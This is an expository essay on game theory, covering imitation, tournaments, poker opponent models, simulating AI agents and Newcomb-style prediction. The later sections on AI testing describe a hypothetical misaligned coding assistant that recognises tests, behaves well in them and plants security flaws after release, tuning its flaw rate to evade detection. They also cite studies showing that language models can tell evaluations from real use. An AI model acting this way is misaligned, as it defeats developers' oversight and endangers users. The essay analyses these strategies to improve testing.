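Many players flooded the market and waited for the program to cut its output. One player did better against the best-response program by repeating a cycle of four outputs. The table leaves out the small random errors that the experimenters added to the program's choices.

| Player's output | Program's output | Player's profit | Program's profit |
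|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The player made 108 units, which drove the price to zero and lost her money for one round. The program's best response to 108 is to make nothing, so she was the only producer in the next round. She made large profits in that round and the next two, while the program gradually returned to the market. The cycle earned her an average of 1,520, which is more than a leader gets and only 2 less than the best possible cycle would have earned. She commented "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

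The imitating program copies the other firm's output if that firm has just earned more and otherwise keeps its own, without predicting anything. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, three of the experimenters (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) examine why the program was so hard to beat. They consider an opponent who knows exactly what the imitator will do in every round and cares only about getting ahead of it. They show that in many games even this opponent can get ahead only by a limited amount, however long they play.

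Two firms that face a price of 12 minus total output, with no costs, show how this works. If the opponent makes *x* units and the imitator makes *y*, the opponent's profit exceeds the imitator's by

$$(x-y)(12-x-y) = (12x - x^2) - (12y - y^2)$$

The difference equals a score for *x* minus the same score for *y*. Suppose the imitator starts at 4 units, which scores 32. To get ahead, the opponent must choose an output with a higher score, say 5 units, which scores 35 and puts her 3 ahead. The imitator then copies her 5 units, so to extend her lead she needs an output that scores more than 35. The highest possible score is 36, at 6 units. Her total lead therefore cannot exceed 36 − 32 = 4, however many rounds they play.

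The same is true in Chicken. If the imitator starts by swerving, an opponent who goes straight earns 4 while the imitator earns 2. This gives the opponent a lead of 2, but the imitator then goes straight in every later round, because a driver who swerves never earns more than one who goes straight. An opponent who wants a high payoff for herself would do better to swerve from the start, which earns them both 3 a round.

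#### Where imitation fails

An imitator does badly at rock-paper-scissors. If it loses with rock against paper, it plays paper next, so the opponent can play scissors and keep winning every round by the same method. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in games with a finite number of actions, an opponent can build an unlimited lead over an imitator only if the game has a similar set of actions, in which each action earns less than some other action in the set when the two meet. Symmetric two-player games with two actions per player have no such set, and neither do common models of price competition, public goods and shared resources.

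Because an imitator copies only successful actions, it avoids a kind of exploitation that works against tit-for-tat. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) describes a game with three actions in which an opponent gains 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds. Tit-for-tat copies whatever the opponent did last, so she can lead it away from a strong action by making a slightly bad move. An imitator would ignore the bad move and keep playing the strong action.

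The theorem covers only relative earnings, however. In the experiment, people earned on average less than half as much against the imitator as against the best-response, fictitious-play or trial-and-error programs, and the imitator's own profits also fell over time. Both firms were overproducing. The fictitious-play program, which does model its opponent, lost to most people but settled at a profit of over 1,000 a round, the highest of any program. An agent should therefore imitate if its goal is to avoid falling behind its opponent, but a crude model that people exploit might earn it more money.

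This depends on who the opponent is. People may have fought the imitator for the lead because many were playing for a place on a public high-score list. An imitator can do very well against a firm that gives its best response to the last round, because once the imitator's output is high, the other firm cuts back and the imitator has no reason to change. Duersch and colleagues cite a proof that, with occasional mistakes, imitators in this game earn more in the long run than the best-responding firms.

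### What tournaments have shown

The best-known evidence for simple rules comes from two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat, the shortest program entered, won the first tournament against 14 others. It also won the second, which had over 60 entries, even though everyone who entered knew the result of the first.

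Several of the losing programs modelled their opponents. One, called Downing, estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after it defected, then chose the action it expected to score more over the long run. It initially assumed that its own behaviour had no effect on the other player, which made defection look best, so it defected on its first two moves. Many opponents then punished it, and it finished tenth. Axelrod concluded that entrants had been too clever and had treated the other player as part of a fixed environment, although that player was reacting to them.

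But Axelrod found that Downing would have won easily if it had initially assumed that other players were responsive. Its problem was a bad first guess, which determined what evidence it went on to collect. Downing's failure therefore only weakly supports the idea that modelling opponents is a mistake.

Later researchers have questioned how much the tournaments prove about tit-for-tat. In 2015, Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman reanalysed the first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner was decided. In 2024, Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper published results from thousands of tournaments among 195 strategies. No strategy did well in all of them. The successful ones tended to be cooperative and ready to retaliate, as Axelrod had said, but they were also clever and adapted to their surroundings.

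#### Programs that read each other's code

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code and played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against that opponent. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* reports 21 entries, some of them intricate. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time and the other two half of the time.

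One reader ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, which gives some reason to doubt that reading the code was pointless.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
| rpglover64 | Defected half of the time, at random | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |
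| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected half of the time, at random | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
| selbram | Ran its opponent's code, and in practice always defected | 34 (joint 4th) | 36.15 (2nd) |
| Quinn | Waited nine seconds and defected, except against programs that always cooperated | 33 (joint 7th) | 37.08 (1st) |

The original ranking was largely luck. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, so chance alone could produce a four-point gap between identical entries, more than the three points that separated first place from third. The prize for coming first also favoured entries with erratic scores, because a program that is usually mediocre will occasionally do very well.

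The field was also unusual. Entrants had to write in Scheme, a language few of them seemed to know well, and many submitted very simple programs. Those who worked hardest designed their programs to deal with other elaborate programs, but faced few of them. One commenter observed that a random program is easy to detect, so a second tournament would probably have been full of programs that checked for randomness and defected when they found it.

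Even the reruns give some support to limited modelling. Quinn's program came first partly because it hurt programs that tried to predict it. Each program had ten seconds to decide. One that ran Quinn's code twice to see what it would do ran out of time and scored 0, whereas a program that defected without trying to predict it would have scored 1.

### Exploiting a model only so far

Poker researchers have looked for ways to use a model of the opponent without relying on it completely. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose more on average than any disadvantage built into her position, but she may fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes. A player who plays the best response to her model profits as much as possible if the model is right, but can lose heavily if it is wrong.

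In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player imagines that her opponent will follow her model with probability *p*, and otherwise will do whatever hurts her most. If *u*(*s*, *m*) is her average payoff from strategy *s* against the model *m*, she chooses *s* to maximise

$$p\,u(s,m) + (1-p)\,\min_{t} u(s,t)$$

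where *t* ranges over everything her opponent could do. If *p* is 0 she plays an equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1 she trusts the model completely.

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The best strategy changes twice as *p* rises.

| Probability *p* that he follows the model | Her strategy | Her average if the model is right | Her average in the worst case |
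|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the available profit with one third of the risk. The method is attractive because giving up a little profit can remove much of the risk. But she still has to choose *p*, and a patient opponent could act as the model predicts for a long time to make her more confident in it.

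Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to avoid this in 2012. Their player keeps a running account of how much her opponent's mistakes have already earned her, and risks no more than that. If *v* is what an equilibrium strategy guarantees her per round and *k* is the balance of the account, she may use any strategy whose worst-case average is at least *v* − *k*. After a round in which her strategy was worth *u* on average against his actual move, the new balance is

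$$k_{\text{new}} = k + u - v$$

The account starts at zero and can never go below it, because *u* is at least *v* − *k*. Her expected total over any number of rounds is therefore at least what an equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed. An opponent who wants to mislead her must first give up some expected payoff to her, and she never loses more than he has given up.

In some games this leaves her with nothing to risk. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy averages 0 against every opponent, so she never builds up an expected gain and can never safely depart from that strategy. But in poker, players can make mistakes that lose them money even against an equilibrium strategy.

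A program can also be very strong without any model of its particular opponent. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, aimed to play close to equilibrium and did not adapt its strategy to exploit them.

### When having no model costs more

Libratus could ignore who it was playing because two-player poker is zero-sum. When players have to coordinate, an equilibrium strategy guarantees very little. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, so a driver still needs to know which side other drivers use.

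In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran into this problem with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves worked together very well but did much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on their partner moving exactly as a copy would. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recordings, generally did better with real people.

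Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, shows the difference between the two settings. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained an agent called DORA without any human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player, zero-sum version of the game. In the full game, however, its style of play was incompatible with that of agents that had learned from human games. The next year, the same group trained agents called Diplodocus to maximise their score, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third.

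These results do not prove that an agent needs a model of people in particular. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained Overcooked agents with varied artificial partners, including unskilled ones, and these agents worked well with people without having seen any human data. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner but in a huge variety of kitchens, and these agents did better with real people than agents from several competing methods. An agent can apparently learn habits that suit many partners without learning about any one of them. This makes it less dependent on a model, but the flexibility came from training with varied partners or in varied kitchens, and practising with copies of itself in one kitchen was not enough.

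#### When the other player hides what he wants

A player who starts without a model of the opponent might hope to learn one during the game. Many algorithms let an uninformed player do this, but the proofs usually assume an opponent who responds to each round without considering what his moves reveal. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its setup, two players choose learning algorithms for a long repeated game, and each algorithm must be a best response to the other. One player knows exactly which game they are playing, while the other has only an imperfect hint.

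They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which he earns as much as a leader would. But in some games, no equilibrium gives her a leader's payoff on average, however long the two play. This is true even if her hint is almost perfect, although the better the hint, the more extreme the game has to be.

In the proof, the two possible games give her identical payoffs and differ only in his, so she lacks a model of his goals and can get one only by watching him. In one game, a leader in her position would choose an action that he likes, and in the other, an action that he doesn't. If she adjusted her choice to what she learned, he could do better by always acting as if they were playing the first game. She can foresee that he would teach her this false pattern, so no stable pair of algorithms lets her profit from what she learns.

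Sometimes a player learns which game she is playing but still can't use that knowledge. If she used it to act as a leader, her opponent would switch to an algorithm that kept her from learning it.

When both players are unsure of the game, starting with better information is not always decisive. In an example from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the player with the poorer hint becomes the better-informed one after one round, because she can identify the game from her own payoff while the other player learns nothing from his.

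In the harder case, the informed player has an advantage because he controls what the other player sees. If she also receives information from outside the game that becomes more accurate over time, she can still get a leader's payoff, because he cannot distort that information by changing how he plays.

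## Simulating an AI agent before dealing with it

A player who can learn about her opponent only from his moves depends on evidence he controls. If the opponent is a computer program, she may also be able to run a copy of it on the situation they are about to face and see what it does. A program's choice depends on its code, its inputs and any random numbers it draws, so someone who has all three can reproduce the choice exactly.

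Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out how this ability changes a game when the other player knows about it. In addition to her usual actions, one player, the simulator, can give up *c* of her payoff to learn which action the other player will take and play her best response to it. He cannot tell whether she has done so. Unlike the follower in Chicken, who always sees the leader's choice, the simulator decides how often to look.

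Whether simulating is worth the cost depends on how predictable he already is. Let π(*b*) be the probability that he takes action *b*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) her payoff when she plays *a* against it. The value of simulating is then

$$\sum_b \pi(b)\,\max_a u(a,b) \;-\; \max_a \sum_b \pi(b)\,u(a,b)$$

This is the gap between the two sides of Good's inequality, so free simulation can hurt her only if it changes his probabilities.

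She should always simulate if the value of simulating is above *c*, and never if it is below *c*. So in any equilibrium where she simulates only some of the time, the value must be exactly *c*. Since the value depends only on his probabilities, he has to be just unpredictable enough to make her indifferent.

### Simulation that makes trust possible

In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. But Bobble could have told it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

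| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble would gain by defecting if Alice trusted the assistant, so she walks out and they both get nothing.

Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to test the assistant. If she tests it, she will trust it only if it cooperates in the test. She cannot test it every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she could save the fee by trusting it without a test. But if she always trusted it without a test, Bobble would defect, so both have to randomise.

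If Bobble defects with probability *d*, Alice's expected gain, in thousands of dollars, is 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates. These are equal when *d* is 7%. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets 150 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates, so cooperating and defecting pay Bobble the same on average when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. At these probabilities, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

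If the test cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750. She would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends only on how tempting it is for Bobble to defect. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, between a finite number of threshold costs, an equilibrium can adjust to a change in the cost through the simulated player's probabilities alone, while the simulator's strategy stays the same. Lowering the cost of simulation therefore does not necessarily make it more frequent.

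The original outcome also remains possible. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, the assistant is so unlikely to pass that the test isn't worth $7,000. Alice then walks out without testing, and Bobble has no reason to change.

Simulation can help both players in any game where the only obstacle to a better outcome is a lack of trust in the simulated player. Kovařík and colleagues formalize this as games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to one action beforehand. They prove that if simulation uses few enough resources, it creates an equilibrium in these games that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it. The result also requires that when several responses are equally good for the simulator, her choice among them never affects the simulated player's payoff.

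*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) studies repeated games in which checking what a partner has done reduces an agent's payoff. In its evolutionary simulations, strategies that no longer check every time spread through the population and promote cooperation. They help most when the temptation to defect is strong, and they also help when agents sometimes act by mistake.

### A free ability that hurts its owner

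Kovařík and colleagues also describe a "commitment game" in which the simulator would be better off without the ability to simulate. She chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first.

| | He plays left | He plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **She plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for him whatever she does (3 instead of 2 if she plays up, and 1 instead of 0 if she plays down). She expects this and plays down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1.

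Suppose someone now pays her a small subsidy each time she simulates. Whatever he does, simulating gives her the best-response payoff plus the subsidy, so she always simulates. He therefore knows she will respond to the action he actually takes. She will play down if he plays left, giving him 1, and up if he plays right, giving him 2, so he switches to right. This leaves her with 1 plus the subsidy.

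She does not have to simulate, but she would gain only if he could see her give up the ability to do so. The same was true of peeking in the card game.

If simulation is free but not subsidized, the original equilibrium still exists alongside the new one, though it is fragile. If there is even a tiny chance that he will play right by accident, she does better to simulate, and once she always simulates, he prefers to play right on purpose.

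Charging her a fee for simulation does not rule out the bad outcome either. Suppose the fee is 0.2. In one equilibrium, she simulates half of the time and otherwise plays up, while he plays left 10% of the time. Playing up gives her 0.9 on average, and so does simulating (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.2). He gets 2 from playing right and an average of 2 from playing left (3 half of the time and 1 the other half). Her average payoff of 0.9 is less than half of what she got without simulation.

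### Other games, and the difficulty of telling them apart

Simulation can also hurt both players by revealing a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites the other to start a business that would earn each of them 100. The invited player would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which her partner could try to guess. A correct guess would leave him with 200 and her with −10, but a wrong one would put him in jail, with a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, he has no reason to try, so they work together.

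If he can cheaply simulate her, he learns the password and takes the money. She foresees this and turns down the business, so both lose the 100 they would have made. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. In some other games, both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. In these games, the simulator would be treated unfairly if they never simulated, the other player would be treated unfairly if the simulator always did, and either of them can refuse to play.

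In zero-sum games, simulation can only help the simulator and hurt the simulated player, which fits the earlier result that information never harms the player who receives it in such games. In Chicken, subsidising simulation has the same effect as letting the simulator see the other player's choice. In games where the players want to coordinate and one way of doing so is better for both, subsidising simulation removes the worse equilibria.

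No known method can quickly tell, for every game, whether simulation helps. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. But the proof relies on games with special patterns in their payoffs. If the payoffs are drawn at random, ties and other coincidences almost never occur, and an algorithm can find all the equilibria that arise when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly, in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

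### When the simulator learns only the probabilities

So far the simulator has learned exactly what the other player will do, even if he chooses at random. That is unrealistic if his program uses random numbers that she cannot reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the probabilities. Against a program that plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, a simulator who foresees each move wins every time, but one who learns only the probabilities gains nothing.

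This weaker form of simulation can fail to produce trust. In their example, Alice decides whether to lend money to Bob, who acts through a robot. Simulating the robot costs her 2. The middle row of the table is an extra option that matters later.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts it partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
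| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that she can only trust the robot fully or walk out. If it cooperates with probability *p*, trusting it is worth

$$20p - 100(1-p) = 120p - 100$$

Bob might begin with a robot that always cooperates. But if he replaced it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, a simulation would still lead Alice to trust it, and he would sometimes get 100. He can keep lowering the rate. At 102/120, or 85%, Alice gains an average of 2 from trusting the robot, exactly what she spent on simulating it.

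Bob has no reason to stop there, because she has already paid for the simulation by the time she sees the result. Trusting the robot is at least as good for her as walking out as long as *p* is at least 100/120, or about 83.3%. If he lowers *p* to that level, she gains nothing by trusting the robot and has lost the 2 she spent on simulating it. She foresees this and does not simulate. Bob then has no reason to make the robot cooperate at all, so she walks out, just as she would have without the ability to simulate.

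If Alice could simulate Bob exactly, she would catch every defection she checked for, so he could not defect a little and still be trusted. When she sees only probabilities, he can cut her profit to almost nothing without giving her a reason to leave.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, this kind of simulation cannot add an equilibrium that is better for both players. The proof assumes that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. He can tailor his response to each of the simulator's moves so that she gets only what she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she gains nothing by simulating him.

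#### What restores the benefit

Giving Alice the option of partial trust stops Bob from going so far. Suppose the robot cannot tell whether she trusts it fully or partially. Partial trust is worth 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 25 to her, which is more than full trust is worth once *p* falls below 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that threshold, Bob averages 29.4 if she trusts the robot fully but only 11.8 if she trusts it partially, so he wants to keep *p* high enough for full trust. Alice then averages 5.9 before the cost of simulating, so she has something to gain.

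In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. When she simulates, she fully trusts the 88.2% robot and walks away from the other. Alice averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. Simulating is worth 2 to Alice because she might be facing the robot that always defects.

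Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob could work on either of two projects. They prefer different ones, and Bob could cheat on either. Without simulation, they may both opt out. If Alice can simulate Bob's robot, there can be an equilibrium in which the robot usually chooses Alice's favourite project and occasionally Bob's. Alice then has a reason to simulate, because she needs to know which project the robot will choose.

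The third case is privacy. A simulator who sees only probabilities cannot learn a randomly generated password, so the business partners in the earlier example could still work together. Kovařík and colleagues use this to show that the weaker form of simulation makes both players better off in some games where exact simulation does not. Determining whether simulation helps is again hard in general, and they prove that it is NP-hard.

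### Simulations inside simulations

Two AI agents could watch a simulation of their own encounter before it takes place. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a case in which two agents watch a single simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma, then play it for real. The real agents defect even if their simulated copies cooperate. They know they are real because they have watched a simulation, whereas the copies had none to watch, and their choices will not affect anything later.

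Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the copies watch a simulation too, whose copies watch another, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running each further simulation. The pair left without a simulation to watch has to act immediately. The pair above watches them and then acts, and this continues until the real agents have seen the whole chain. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs.

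An agent in the chain cannot tell whether it is real. Suppose every agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gets 4 if it is real, but the chance of that is 1%. If it is simulated, the pair above sees the defection and defects too, as does every pair after them, so the real payoff is 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

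This is the same calculation that a player makes in a repeated game with a 99% chance of another round. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two settings are strategically equivalent, in that any pair of strategies produces the same expected payoffs in both once those of the repeated game are scaled to a per-round average. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, because its agents act first, and the real encounter corresponds to the last. If *p* is the chance of a further simulation, the real encounter comes after exactly *k* simulated ones with probability

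$$p^k(1-p)$$

This is also the weight of round *k* + 1 in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts *p* times as much as the one before.

The equivalence brings the drawbacks of repeated games as well as the benefits. When *p* is high enough, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, including unfair ones. For example, whenever the number of simulations they have seen is a multiple of ten, one agent might insist on defecting while the other cooperates. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that the device would help in practice, but Kovarik and colleagues expect it to, because people would have to agree to use it and would do so only if each expected to gain.

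A fixed limit on the number of simulations can also undo cooperation. If the device can run at most three simulations, a pair that has seen three knows that it is real and defects. A pair that has seen two knows that any pair above it will defect regardless, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies to pairs that have seen one or none. Cooperation fails in the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when both players know which round is the last.

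### When an agent can recognise a simulation

In the original simulation game, the simulation is perfectly accurate, only one player can simulate, and the other player cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter. Alice must also be sure that the code she tested is the code she will deal with. The versions with unpredictable randomness and joint simulation relax the first two assumptions. The third, that the other player cannot detect a simulation, matters most for AI systems, because developers already test copies of their systems before release and hope the released systems will behave the same way. Volkswagen's diesel cars defeated emissions tests with software that detected the tests and temporarily reduced pollution.

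An example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. An AI agent manages a user's money. Investing it is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3. The user simulates the agent once and hands over the money only if the copy invests. An agent that can recognise the simulation invests there, steals in reality and gets 3. One that cannot must steal with the same probability *p* both times, which gives it an average of

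$$(1-p)\,[\,3p + (1-p)\,] = (1-p)(1+2p)$$

The highest possible value is 9/8, at *p* = 1/4. The simulation therefore removes most of the agent's gain, but the user still loses the money with probability 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%.

#### More tests, and partial detection

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a coding assistant. The developer runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, only if they reveal no security flaws, releases it and uses it 10,000 times. The paper assumes a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it aims to plant such flaws once it is in use.

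A misaligned assistant that planted a flaw 1% of the time regardless of the tests would almost certainly be caught. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant would take the tests into account when choosing its rate. If it cannot tell tests from real use, and cares only about planting flaws, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and plants an average of 10 flaws if it does. Testing still usually catches it, and limits the damage when it passes. If it can always recognise a test, it behaves well in all of them and the results are no evidence of its intentions.

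An assistant may also be able to tell only sometimes whether it is being tested, because only some tasks contain a conclusive clue. If these clues tend to appear in real use, the assistant can plant flaws only when it finds one. It then passes every test, however many the developer runs. If the clues tend to appear in tests instead, the absence of a clue suggests real use. The assistant may then plant a flaw and be caught, because some tests contain no clue. For a developer, tests that occasionally look artificial may therefore be less dangerous than real tasks that clearly could not be tests.

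Simulation is also less useful if the person running it cannot recognise harm. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can cause a lesser harm nobody will notice. A misaligned assistant always prefers causing this harm to cooperating, so it never behaves properly, however many tests it faces.

A developer could try to keep an AI system from remembering whether it has already been tested. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show that combining simulated tests with this kind of forgetting can expose a misaligned system during testing and restrain its behaviour afterwards. The forgetting benefits the developer by limiting what the simulated agent knows about its own situation.

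Working out how a forgetful agent would behave is difficult in larger problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 61 test problems, some of which involve testing AI agents in simulation. A leading commercial solver, which looks for the best possible strategy, failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching, a family of algorithms, quickly found strategies that no small adjustment could improve, but these may not be the best overall.

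#### What current models can detect

Language models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal which kind they thought each one was. They scored the models by how often a randomly chosen test transcript ranked as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

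These scores do not show how often a model is certain, which is what matters most in the example with clues. They also measure whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether they consider the question while working. Some of this ability may rely on differences unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed depended on which model had written them, and they had to correct for this.

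*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction inside six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. A simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

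Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Most of these models therefore did not behave like the strategic assistant in the theory. But a strategic agent would try to keep the difference too small to notice, so a small measured gap is weaker evidence about a capable schemer than about an ordinary model.

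## Predicting agents that predict you, and the race to commit first

An AI system that recognises a test has some model of the person testing it, so each is predicting the other. Decision theorists study such cases through Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more. Yet agents who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

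Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes. Taking one box cannot fill a box that is already empty, so the theory recommends taking both. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this the standard academic theory, but object that it can do badly when others act on good guesses about what the agent will choose. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, agents who take one box average $1,000,000*p*, and agents who take both average $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *p*). Those who take one box do better once *p* exceeds 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

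Researchers disagree about how often such problems arise. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face one whenever its programmers know it well enough to predict it with, say, 90% accuracy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that most supposed everyday examples are ordinary cases of cause and effect. For instance, a job candidate who resolves to be bold makes a better impression because the resolution changes how the candidate behaves. DiGiovanni adds that a causal agent who sees a Newcomb problem coming can commit beforehand to taking one box.

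### A weak predictor and a strong agent

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually much more powerful than the agent. The computer scientist Gary Drescher reversed this in a problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has little computing power and can reason about the agent only in general terms, while the agent can reproduce the predictor's entire calculation.

1. The agent runs the predictor's calculation and learns whether the opaque box is full.
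2. If it is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000.
3. If it is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing.
4. The agent therefore takes both, whatever the calculation shows.
5. The predictor cannot follow the agent's thinking in detail, but it can work through steps 1 to 4 in the abstract. It concludes that the agent will take both, and leaves the opaque box empty.
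6. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent too weak for the first step would not know what the box held. It might reason that the predictor had probably foreseen its choice, whatever that was, and so take one box. The predictor could foresee this too, so the weaker agent would get $1 million.

Vladimir Slepnev made the problem mathematically precise in 2011, using programs that search for proofs about each other. Demski (2017) explains in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the agent in this version has more computing time, but the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor can therefore prove what the agent will do without running it, and the agent can learn the predictor's answer by running it. If the two swap advantages, the agent can prove that the predictor will correctly foresee its choice, so it takes one box. A capable agent therefore does not always lose, but it does lose when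 it treats the prediction as a settled fact unrelated to its own choice.

### The division game

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a bargaining problem in which foresight is harmful. A human and an AI agent divide $10 as in the Copenhagen demand game. Each writes down a whole number of dollars, and both get nothing if the numbers add up to more than 10. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human cannot simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and write 1. The human writes 9, and the agent foresees this, writes 1 and gets $1.

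In the division game, unlike the Copenhagen experiment, nobody moves first. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* saw nothing new in the result, because a player who shows a number and leaves the room would do just as well. But that player has to show the number, while the human in the division game announces nothing and makes no binding commitment, because the agent works out the number itself. Schelling's buyer could escape a seller's demands by being unable to receive mail, but an agent that simulates its opponent learns the demand without receiving a message.

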